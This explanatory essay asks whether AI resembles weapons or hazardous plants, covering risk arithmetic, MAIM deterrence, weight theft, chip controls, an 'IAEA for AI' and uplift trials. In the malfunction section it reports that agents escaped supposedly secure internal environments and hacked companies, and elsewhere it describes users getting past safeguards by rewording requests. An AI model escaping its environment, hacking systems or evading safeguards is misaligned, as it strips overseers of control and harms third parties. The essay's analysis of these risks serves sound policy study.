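# Are intelligent machines dangerous in the way that weapons and hazardous industrial plants are?

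## What makes a weapon or an industrial plant dangerous?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which normally take human intelligence, such as writing text or computer code. People who warn about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons, while people who want to regulate it often compare it to nuclear power stations or chemical works, which governments license and inspect because they are useful but can kill. A government that thinks of AI as a weapon will try to keep it out of the wrong hands, whereas one that thinks of it as a plant will want to stop it going wrong, whoever owns it.

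Which comparison fits depends on whether somebody chooses to do harm with AI, people lose control of it, or something happens that has no parallel in weapons or plants. Another question is whether the danger lies in the machine or in the people around it. Some philosophers hold the value-neutrality thesis, that artefacts carry no moral value and only their uses do. Somebody may also have to answer for the harm, morally and legally, and with AI it is often unclear who that should be.

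### Hazard and risk

Safety specialists distinguish between hazard and risk, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. OPSS, the British regulator of product safety, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". A tank of chlorine is a hazard even if it never leaks. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, uses the example of water on a floor. If a barrier keeps people out of the room, the hazard remains because the water is still slippery, but the risk is small because hardly anyone can slip on it.

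Chlorine is also an example of how engineers quantify risk. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water and often store it as a liquid under pressure. If the vessel bursts, the liquid boils off into a heavy, poisonous gas. Inspectors at the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advise on what may be built near such sites. They take their starting figures from *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017), a handbook by CEMHD5, the HSE division responsible for chemicals and explosives. The normal figure for the catastrophic failure of a chlorine pressure vessel is 2 in a million per year, half of which allows for outside events such as floods, earthquakes and aircraft crashes. The figure rises to 4 in a million where site conditions make failure more likely.

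A real accident gives some idea of the other half of the sum, the likely casualties. On 6 January 2005, in Graniteville, South Carolina, a wrongly set switch diverted a freight train travelling at about 47 miles an hour from the main line into a parked train. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192*, the crash tore open one of three tank cars of chlorine, and the gas killed the train's engineer and eight other people. The board found that about 554 people went to hospital with breathing difficulties and some 5,400 had to leave the area for several days.

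Suppose that a burst storage tank would also kill nine people. The expected yearly loss is the chance of a rupture in any one year multiplied by the deaths it would cause:

2/1,000,000 × 9 = 0.000018 deaths per year

That is about one death for every 56,000 years of the tank's use. A full assessment also counts leaks. In the HSE figures, a hole 6 millimetres across is twenty times as likely as a burst, though it would normally do much less damage. The assessor therefore repeats the multiplication for each size of hole and adds the results.

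Both factors are rough estimates. *The Graniteville Chlorine Disaster*, published by CTIF, an international association of fire services, says casualties could have reached the hundreds, perhaps even the thousands, if the wind and the time of day had been different. If a rupture killed 1,000 people instead of nine, the expected loss from the same tank would be 0.002 deaths a year, more than a hundred times as much. Estimates of the chance of rupture vary too. CEMHD5 lists others beside its own, including 6 in a million, from a 1981 Dutch study, and 41 in a million, from a British draft of the same year that the inspectors thought too pessimistic.

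Still, engineers can use records of past operation to estimate how often equipment fails. A 1983 survey of liquefied petroleum gas tanks covered 280,000 vessel-years (the number of tanks multiplied by the years each had stood) and found no catastrophic failures. HSE staff calculated from this that the yearly failure rate was probably below 2.5 in a million. AI has no such record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, found that systematic data on how common and how severe AI's harms are remains limited for most of the risks it examined.

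An expected loss also doesn't show how many people could die at once. A tank that bursts once in 500,000 years and kills 1,000 people when it does has the same expected loss as a machine that kills one person every 500 years, but few people would feel the same about the two. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers British sites where a major accident could happen, requires decision-makers to consider the concerns of society as well as the risk to each individual.

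### Danger by intent and danger by failure

On 22 April 1915, German forces released around 160 tonnes of chlorine against Allied lines near the Belgian town of Ypres. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), begins its history of modern chemical warfare with this attack. The gas escaped because commanders decided to release it, not because a vessel failed, so equipment failure rates would not have helped predict the attack.

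Weapons are dangerous by intent. Their makers build them to harm, and they cause harm when someone chooses to use them and they work. An industrial plant is dangerous by failure, because its owners build it to produce something useful, such as clean water or electricity, and it causes harm when they lose control of it. Graniteville was an accident of this kind, although it happened on a railway. The crew of the parked train had made a mistake, and nobody intended harm.

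The precautions therefore differ. Governments rely on bans, guards, export controls and the threat of retaliation to protect against weapons. A plant's owners can prevent accidents by strengthening the vessel, training the crew or keeping less chlorine on the site. Engineers call the last approach, which removes or shrinks the hazard itself, inherent safety. Owners also face what the sociologist Charles Perrow called system accidents, in which several failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. Better engineering makes a plant safer for everyone, but preventing a weapon from going off by accident doesn't make it less deadly to its target.

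The public also accepts industrial plants on terms it would hardly offer for weapons. According to HSE guidance, people tolerate some industrial risks to get the benefits, and in return they expect operators to assess the risks properly, keep them as low as is reasonably practicable and review them periodically.

Many things can be dangerous both as weapons and as industrial hazards. *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), records that chlorine is very widely used in industry and has also been used as a weapon in recent times. The OPCW oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and its *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains how the treaty defines them. Shells, spray tanks and other devices count if they were specifically designed for chemical attacks. A toxic chemical counts unless its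 owner makes, stores or uses it for a purpose the treaty permits, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep a tank of chlorine, but the same tank is already a chemical weapon if its owner is planning an attack. Similarly, police may use tear gas at home, but the treaty bans its use as a method of warfare.

Dual-use technology serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Fissile material, such as enriched uranium or plutonium, can fuel a reactor or a bomb, though a bomb normally needs a purer grade. Laboratories grow pathogens to develop vaccines, but someone could also release them on purpose. Ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, has killed people in both attacks and accidents. A bomber used it against a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and a badly kept store of it exploded in the port of Beirut in 2020.

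Airliners, too, have killed people both in accidents and in deliberate attacks. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, cites the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, and the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which hijackers used airliners that were working properly and caused around 3,000 casualties. Even work on weapons can kill by accident, as when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 and 68 people died within six weeks.

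Ortega groups civil nuclear power, aviation, risky life sciences research and the most advanced AI together as "security-critical" sectors, because the worst case in each could kill thousands of people within months. Ortega could cite past deaths in the other three sectors, but in early 2025 the case for including AI rested on experts' warnings and on how quickly OpenAI's ratings of its own systems had risen from "low" to "medium" risk. The grouping suits Ortega's purpose, which is to argue for a rule requiring AI companies to report incidents, because a government wants to know about a developing disaster whatever its cause. It is less useful for choosing precautions, because measures against deliberate misuse, such as locked doors, don't prevent accidents caused by faults such as a corroded valve.

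### Models, agents and the people who run them

Programmers train a modern AI system on examples rather than writing it rule by rule. The system is a large network of simple calculating units, and each time it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths, called weights, are numbers that store what the network has learned, and they are saved in a file. The trained program is called a model. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but a computer can copy its weights like any other file.

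People mostly use AI models as part of larger systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Its builders connect a model to a memory and to tools such as a web browser. The model plans a step, takes it, checks the result and plans the next, with little or no human supervision. An agent can therefore do harm directly, for example by deleting files, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it.

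Safeguards are measures that stop a system from doing harm or helping with it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that block harmful questions and answers, monitor what people do with the system and limit who may use it. Most of these measures make it harder to get the model to do something dangerous, but leave it able to. Because no single measure is reliable, developers use several at once. Even so, Bengio and colleagues found that users could sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into small steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, mainly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

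Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, alter and run. These models are valuable for research and for people who could never afford to train their own. But the company that releases one cannot recall it, and anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards more easily and can then use the model without anyone else knowing what they do with it.

The developer is the firm that trains a model, the deployer is the firm that offers or runs it in a product, and the user is the person who gives it tasks. When a bank's website has a chatbot that runs on another company's model, that company is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the customer asking about a mortgage is the user. One firm can be all three, as when an AI company uses its own agents on its own computers. With an open-weight model, more people may be involved, since somebody can retrain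 it and pass it on, and the original developer may never find out. The owner of a chlorine works normally controls the tank, the valves and the staff, whereas control of an AI system is often spread over several parties, none of whom sees everything the others do.

### Misuse, malfunction and effects on society

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is deliberate harm that a person causes with the help of an AI system. It includes fraud, blackmail, fake sexual images of real people, manipulation, cyberattacks and the making of biological or chemical weapons. The evidence is much firmer for cyberattacks, in which criminals and state-backed hackers already use AI, than for biological weapons, where it is indirect. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models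 would help novices make biological weapons. Malicious use corresponds to danger by intent, but the AI systems involved are usually dual-use. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a set of real software, which is as useful for repairing the software as for attacking it.

A malfunction is a failure of the system to work as its developer or user intended. Common examples are invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. The most serious is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot stop it in time. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, and judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems were not capable of this. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that by August 2026 agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached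 the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Malfunction is the counterpart of danger by failure, but the likeness is imperfect because an AI agent, unlike a burst tank, can seek access to other systems.

Systemic risks arise from the effects of widespread AI use on society as a whole. (The European Union's AI Act uses the term differently, for risks specific to the most capable models.) They differ from the risks of weapons and industrial plants because they can arise without an attacker or a breakdown, when many people use AI much as its makers intended. Workers may lose their jobs to AI. The early evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed showed no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. People who rely on AI may also think less critically or trust its answers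 too readily. Tens of millions of people now use AI "companion" apps, and a small share of these users show signs of growing loneliness.

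## Is an AI system like a weapon?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories asked the world to take the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as seriously as "pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind today's systems, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable ones.

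The signatories were comparing the scale of the possible harm. They did not claim that AI works like a bomb, and most pandemics, which are also on their list, begin without anyone intending them. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the world had cooperated to lower the risk of nuclear war and that AI would need the same effort.

Two years later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made a stronger claim in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They class AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology as a "catastrophic dual-use" technology, one that nations need for their strength but that could also kill on a mass scale. They think people who liken AI to electricity or the printing press miss the danger to national security.

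The case made by Hendrycks and colleagues concerns both terrorists and states. An AI system that knows virology or can break into computers would let a small group mount attacks that once only great powers could, and they think the attacker has the advantage in both bioterrorism and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Among states, nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the country attacked could still retaliate. Advanced AI might help one of them track every enemy submarine, find every mobile launcher or shoot down every incoming missile, and that country could then attack without fearing retaliation. They also think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up the invention of every other weapon. These are forecasts, and much of the argument for treating AI as a weapon depends on them.

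### Weapons that contain AI, and AI as a weapon

Armies already put AI into weapons, such as drones that can follow a target without a pilot. The weapon is the drone with its explosive charge, and the AI is a component, like a gunsight. Diplomats have long discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the talks expanded to New York in 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026). An AI system with no munition attached is harder to classify. In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026), on the blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argued that it made little sense to call a chatbot a weapon, since it could only advise or persuade, but that agents are weapons because they can carry out attacks themselves. The chemical weapons treaty offers a more careful test, since it classes a toxic chemical by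 the purpose for which its owner holds it. By that test, an agent that a gang keeps to break into hospital computers is a weapon, but it would not be one if the hospital's own staff used it to look for weak points.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a counterpart for AI, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which countries threaten each other's AI projects.

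Suppose country A starts a crash programme to build superintelligence. Its rival, B, can foresee that if the programme succeeds, A may lose control of the system, which would endanger everybody, or keep control and gain a lead that B can never make up. Either outcome would endanger B, so it has a reason to stop the programme early.

B also has the means to stop A. Its spies can find out what A is doing, and its hackers, or insiders it has bribed or blackmailed, can then sabotage A's training runs in ways that look like ordinary bugs, much as the Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that isn't enough, B can openly attack the datacentre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and as a last resort threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. A could try to bury its datacentre, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take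 three to five times as long and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. A therefore expects to lose its investment and doesn't start, and B holds back for the same reason.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position, but that governments should make it more stable. It recommends that each side tell the other what kinds of project it would sabotage and how, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a datacentre for the start of a war. Large datacentres should be far from cities, and rivals should be able to inspect them, so that they are less likely to bomb one that only runs a consumer chatbot. The paper also proposes that governments agree not to fortify datacentres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

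MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. MAD uses the threat of revenge to deter a country from using weapons it already has, while MAIM is supposed to use the threat of attack to keep a country from acquiring something in the first place. Plans for preventive war are closer precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal to strike the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. Israel and the United States did bomb Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the United States or China attacked a datacentre in the other country, it would risk nuclear war, which makes the threat harder to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that bombing would probably be unnecessary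 because cyberattacks would be enough.

B must also judge from outside how far A has got. Radar and satellites can pick up a missile launch, but a datacentre training a dangerous model looks much like one training a harmless model. B risks waiting too long to deter anything, or acting too soon and attacking a neighbour for nothing. Inspection would help. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests letting an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the project keeps to the rules, so that no human inspector learns any secrets, but calls this idea speculative.

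### The parallel with industrialisation

Critics most often object that AI has thousands of uses, few of which involve hurting anyone. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) called AI the "very opposite" of nuclear weapons in this respect, since developers increasingly design it for mass use. They also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The evidence on misuse and loss of control has grown since, but their point about AI's many uses doesn't depend on that evidence.

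Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI is not a weapon at all. They note that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy and that nuclear technology has had its most important effect on world politics through the bomb, whereas even armies will mostly use AI for things like analysing information and planning maintenance. They add that owning one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's standing at once, while owning one mediocre AI model changes very little. A better model is worth somewhat more, as with engines or aircraft carriers.

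Some people fear that AI could teach unskilled people to make weapons of mass destruction. Horowitz and Kahn reply that training more physicists also makes such weapons easier to acquire, and nobody regulates physics degrees like weapons. The parallel is weak because a university needs years to train one physicist, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Researchers have run several experiments to measure how much help people actually get from AI.

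Ownership is another difference, and it led to a dispute in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared AI to nuclear weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson took the comparison literally and argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. Smith agreed, because a state that loses its monopoly on force can no longer enforce its laws.

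In March the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. "A nuclear bomb does one thing," Patel wrote, while AI resembles industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy. By Thompson's logic, a nineteenth-century government could have seized any factory it liked. Industrialisation also brought chemical weapons and aerial bombing, but free societies restricted those weapons without taking over industry as a whole. Patel would likewise ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that are already unacceptable when a human commits them, and would set legal limits on governments' use of AI for surveillance.

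The industrial comparison describes what AI does in the economy better than the nuclear one does, but it has a gap as a guide to control. A textile mill cannot make poison gas, so a country that wanted gas had to build a separate plant, which an inspector could find. With AI, the same program may do both useful and harmful work, depending on the request. A ban on harmful uses then depends on catching people in the act or on safeguards that recognise harmful requests. In the same month, Bhaskar Chakravorti argued in *Foreign Policy* for the nuclear parallel over the industrial one because AI's early years have the same brinkmanship and inadequate institutions, though he was comparing the politics of the two technologies more than how they work. Amodei has used both comparisons in a single sentence.

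The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Patel accepts that no private company should hold the technology if one ever gains an insurmountable lead, but expects many competitors to stay close together. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the idea unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on that advantage. Much of the disagreement over whether AI is like a nuclear weapon is therefore about whether anyone can get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Nobody can settle that question by looking at today's AI systems.

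### Pathogen research and encryption

Nuclear weapons are unusually easy to guard, unlike pathogen research and encryption. Encryption software scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, and governments once tried to control it as a weapon.

| | Nuclear weapons | Pathogen research | Encryption | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Destruction, or the threat of it | Vaccines, treatments, knowledge of disease | Keeping information secret | Almost any mental work |
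| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Skill, samples, laboratory equipment | Nothing beyond a computer | Advanced chips, many to train a leading model and far fewer to run it |
| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs new material | Microbes multiply, but growing them takes skill | Anyone can copy the software | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |
| Detectability | High, since the materials leave traces | Low, since a small laboratory looks like any other | Low | Large datacentres are easy to see, copied weights are not |
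| Benefit to defenders | Deterrence | Large, but vaccines take time | Very large | Large in computer security, less certain against pathogens |
| Who holds it | Nine states | Universities, companies, governments | Almost everyone | A few companies lead, but anyone can download open-weight models |

Much of the danger in pathogen research, as in AI, lies in information. No government could withdraw a full recipe for a biological weapon once somebody had published it, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the same is true of a model's weights. They also borrow precautions from biology. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for part of a known pathogen, and AI developers can similarly screen requests to their models. For open-weight models, where the developer sees no requests, they want an international agreement that nobody will release a model as capable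 as an expert virologist. Such a rule would withhold more than suppressing a recipe does, because a capable model's weights also contain everything else it has learned, most of it harmless.

The history of encryption suggests that it is hard to keep software within borders. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption programs as munitions and restricted their export. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. While prosecutors were still investigating Zimmermann, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which people could export freely. But encryption protects its users and cannot break into anything, so the controls mostly hurt people trying to defend themselves. An AI system, by contrast, can find holes in software and exploit them. The failure of the encryption controls is a reason to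 doubt that controls on a model's weights would hold once the model is public, but it doesn't follow that they would be pointless.

### Twenty-five kilograms and one terabyte

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't secretly divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors judge how much missing material should worry them by using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which the possibility of somebody making a bomb "cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA sets this at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. For natural uranium, which is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the figure is 10 tonnes.

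The IAEA uses these quantities to plan inspections. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as the minimum needed for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. The IAEA estimates that a country with highly enriched uranium metal would need seven to ten days to turn it into finished bomb parts if the workshops and all other components were ready. A country starting from low-enriched uranium would need three to twelve months.

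Now take a file of weights that holds one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and send it over a fast commercial line that carries 10 gigabits a second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

The transfer takes about 13 minutes. A real example is Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026. The weights total 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and would take about 21 minutes to send over the same line.

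Stealing an AI model's weights differs from stealing uranium mainly because the thief copies the file and leaves the original in place. If someone takes 25 kilograms of uranium, inspectors can notice the loss by comparing the owner's records with the stock. A second bomb also requires more uranium, while the thousandth copy of a file is as easy to make as the first. Speed is a smaller difference. Inspectors have days or months to raise the alarm about missing uranium, but a company that discovers a theft of weights the next morning is too late to stop the transfer.

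The calculation makes theft look more useful than it is in one way, because weights are useless without hardware to run them. Just holding Kimi K3's 1,560 gigabytes in memory takes at least 20 chips of 80 gigabytes each, a common size for high-end AI chips. Few people have that many at home, but they can easily rent them. Willison counted seven companies offering the model through one online marketplace within days of its release, most of them at $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends in. A company that rents out a model can at least watch for suspicious customers.

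Developers who keep their weights private can also store them on guarded servers. The know-how behind a model is harder to protect. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, point out that it exists in documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They still think companies can reduce the risk substantially with practical precautions.

### Chips in place of uranium

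Because AI model files are easy to copy, governments might instead control the machines that produce them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They argue that a model's performance depends heavily on how much computing went into training it, and they cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the two. Chips are physical objects, and very few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

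The proposed system borrows much from nuclear inspection. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer. Officials would visit datacentres to count the chips, and tamper-evident cameras would record between visits, as they do at nuclear sites. Unlike uranium, a chip can also transmit information about itself. It could estimate which country it is in by timing signals from several known places. It could also be designed to stop working unless its electronic permit was renewed at regular intervals.

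Controls on chips can fail in several ways. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden store of them is harder to find than a hidden store of uranium. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports that smugglers were already getting Nvidia's most advanced chips into China on a large scale. Export controls also give the excluded country a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and Horowitz and Kahn think the controlling country gains only some years. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, whereas no comparable advance will reduce the fissile material needed for a bomb by a factor of ten.

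The release of weights weakens the comparison even more. The scarcity of chips mainly limits those who want to train a leading model. Once someone has trained one and published the weights, everyone else can use it without paying for the training, as if one country could enrich uranium and send it to all the others for free. Kimi K3 came out almost four years after the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so the controls may have delayed it but did not prevent it.

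How much this matters depends on whom the controls are meant to stop. Horowitz and Kahn are mainly concerned with states, and doubt that one state can keep AI from another for long. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They think it implausible that companies could protect their secrets from a superpower, and aim their controls at terrorists and small pariah states. A terrorist group isn't going to build a chip factory, but it doesn't need to train a model either if it can download one and rent the hardware. Chip controls are therefore least useful against the small groups that Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to stop, which is presumably why they add the rule against releasing dangerous weights. The controls are most useful against a government that wants to train a very large model in secret, because it would need tens of thousands of chips in one or a few places.

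### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

The IAEA was founded in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that would accept limits on its use. OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar agency for AI in 2023, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, did so again at a summit in New Delhi in 2026 (Kalak, *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*, 2026). In May 2026 the company backed the idea of an international body led by the United States with China as a member, according to *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The head of the United Nations has also asked countries to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

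People mean different things by an "IAEA for AI". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes one essential part in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*: the agency would have access to the chip supply chain, know where the largest datacentres are and be able to inspect them. This part looks feasible, since a building that uses as much electricity as a town is difficult to hide.

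Although Afina and Lewis oppose the nuclear model for AI, they consider the IAEA's record extraordinarily good, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Its inspectors found several countries breaking the rules, and in every case but North Korea this helped persuade the offenders to change course. But the agency can only inspect and report, so enforcement is left to other governments. Brundage takes the conflict over Iran's nuclear programme as a sign that an IAEA for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises.

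The IAEA also had a political foundation that AI lacks, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everybody what nuclear weapons did. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and an agency would need their consent to inspect their datacentres. Afina and Lewis would start with a less ambitious kind of body, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before their sale, or the UN's climate panel, which gathers evidence on which governments can agree. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. An AI agency could also borrow individual methods from the IAEA. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses how each of 24 such methods might apply to AI.

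### Lessons from an imperfect comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) examines how scholars use the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for works in English that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or policy, and added others from their reference lists. She excluded works that mentioned the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI, which left 43 works.

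She sorted them into four problem areas. Some cover the 1930s and 1940s, when scientists foresaw the atomic bomb and tried to control it. Others cover strategy between rival states, including MAIM, or international institutions and treaties. The newest group is about how governments regulate domestic nuclear power stations to prevent accidents.

Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ greatly. It supplies concepts, such as the arms race. Scholars who started from arms race theory came to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon, though competition in military AI may be. Stafford and colleagues combined the theory with models of competition for patents and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

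Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first nuclear bombs, despite its extreme secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until the last moment in the belief that secrecy will keep their rivals far behind. In the 1940s, serious people also proposed that nations hand over their most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, and this precedent makes bold ideas for AI easier to discuss.

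Hatz reviewed only works whose authors thought nuclear history held useful lessons, so it is unsurprising that they found some. Her finding is good evidence that the comparison helps people think, but it cannot show that policies derived from it would work. Her own survey of the literature on an IAEA for AI is a reason for caution, because most of the analyses stress how poorly the original agency's model would transfer to AI.

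One of the failures she discusses is relevant to the proposals of 2026. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study is among the 43, attribute the refusal to Soviet suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, which the superpowers could agree on because each was by then vulnerable to the other and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. An American-led body for AI would give China much the same reason for suspicion, even if China were a member.

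## How much more harm can people do with AI than without it?

Comparing AI to a weapon makes sense only if AI lets people do much more harm than they could with a search engine, a library and some patience. Researchers call the difference uplift, though the word can also cover benefits. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it broadly as any change that access to AI makes in what people can do. In the debate about weapons, it means how much AI increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task.

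### The arithmetic of uplift

Uplift is only one of three factors that determine how much damage AI adds:

extra expected harm = number of attempts × rise in chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals send a billion fraudulent emails a year, one in 100,000 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1,000. AI makes the emails more convincing, and the success rate goes up by half. That is a rise of only 0.000005, but there are a great many emails:

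1,000,000,000 × 0.000005 × $1,000 = $5,000,000 a year

Now suppose that 20 pupils a year try to break into their school's computer to change their grades. AI raises their chance of success from 10% to 60%, and each break-in costs the school $2,000 to put right:

20 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $20,000 a year

The increase in the chance of success is 100,000 times as large as in the fraud example, but the extra harm is 1/250 as large.

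Few groups try to use biological weapons, but the harm could be enormous. If five groups in a decade tried to start an epidemic that would kill a million people, and AI raised each group's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, expected deaths would rise by 5,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why some people worry about AI giving even slight help with biological weapons. No trial with a few hundred participants could detect a rise that small in the chance of success.

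The formula assumes that AI doesn't change how many people try. Suppose instead that AI raises the number of groups from five to ten, and each group's chance of success from 1% to 1.1%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.05 to 0.11, and nearly all of the increase comes from the five new groups. The formula also uses the rise in percentage points, whereas researchers often report a ratio. Doubling adds 30 percentage points to a 30% chance but almost nothing to a chance of one in a million.

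### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of this so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a well-stocked laboratory on five tasks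 that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without, though that difference could also be due to chance. The AI group also got further through almost every procedure, even when they didn't finish.

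This is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks, because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual results are compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by anywhere from 0.25 to 2.6, and the upper figure would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 17%. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide margin of error.

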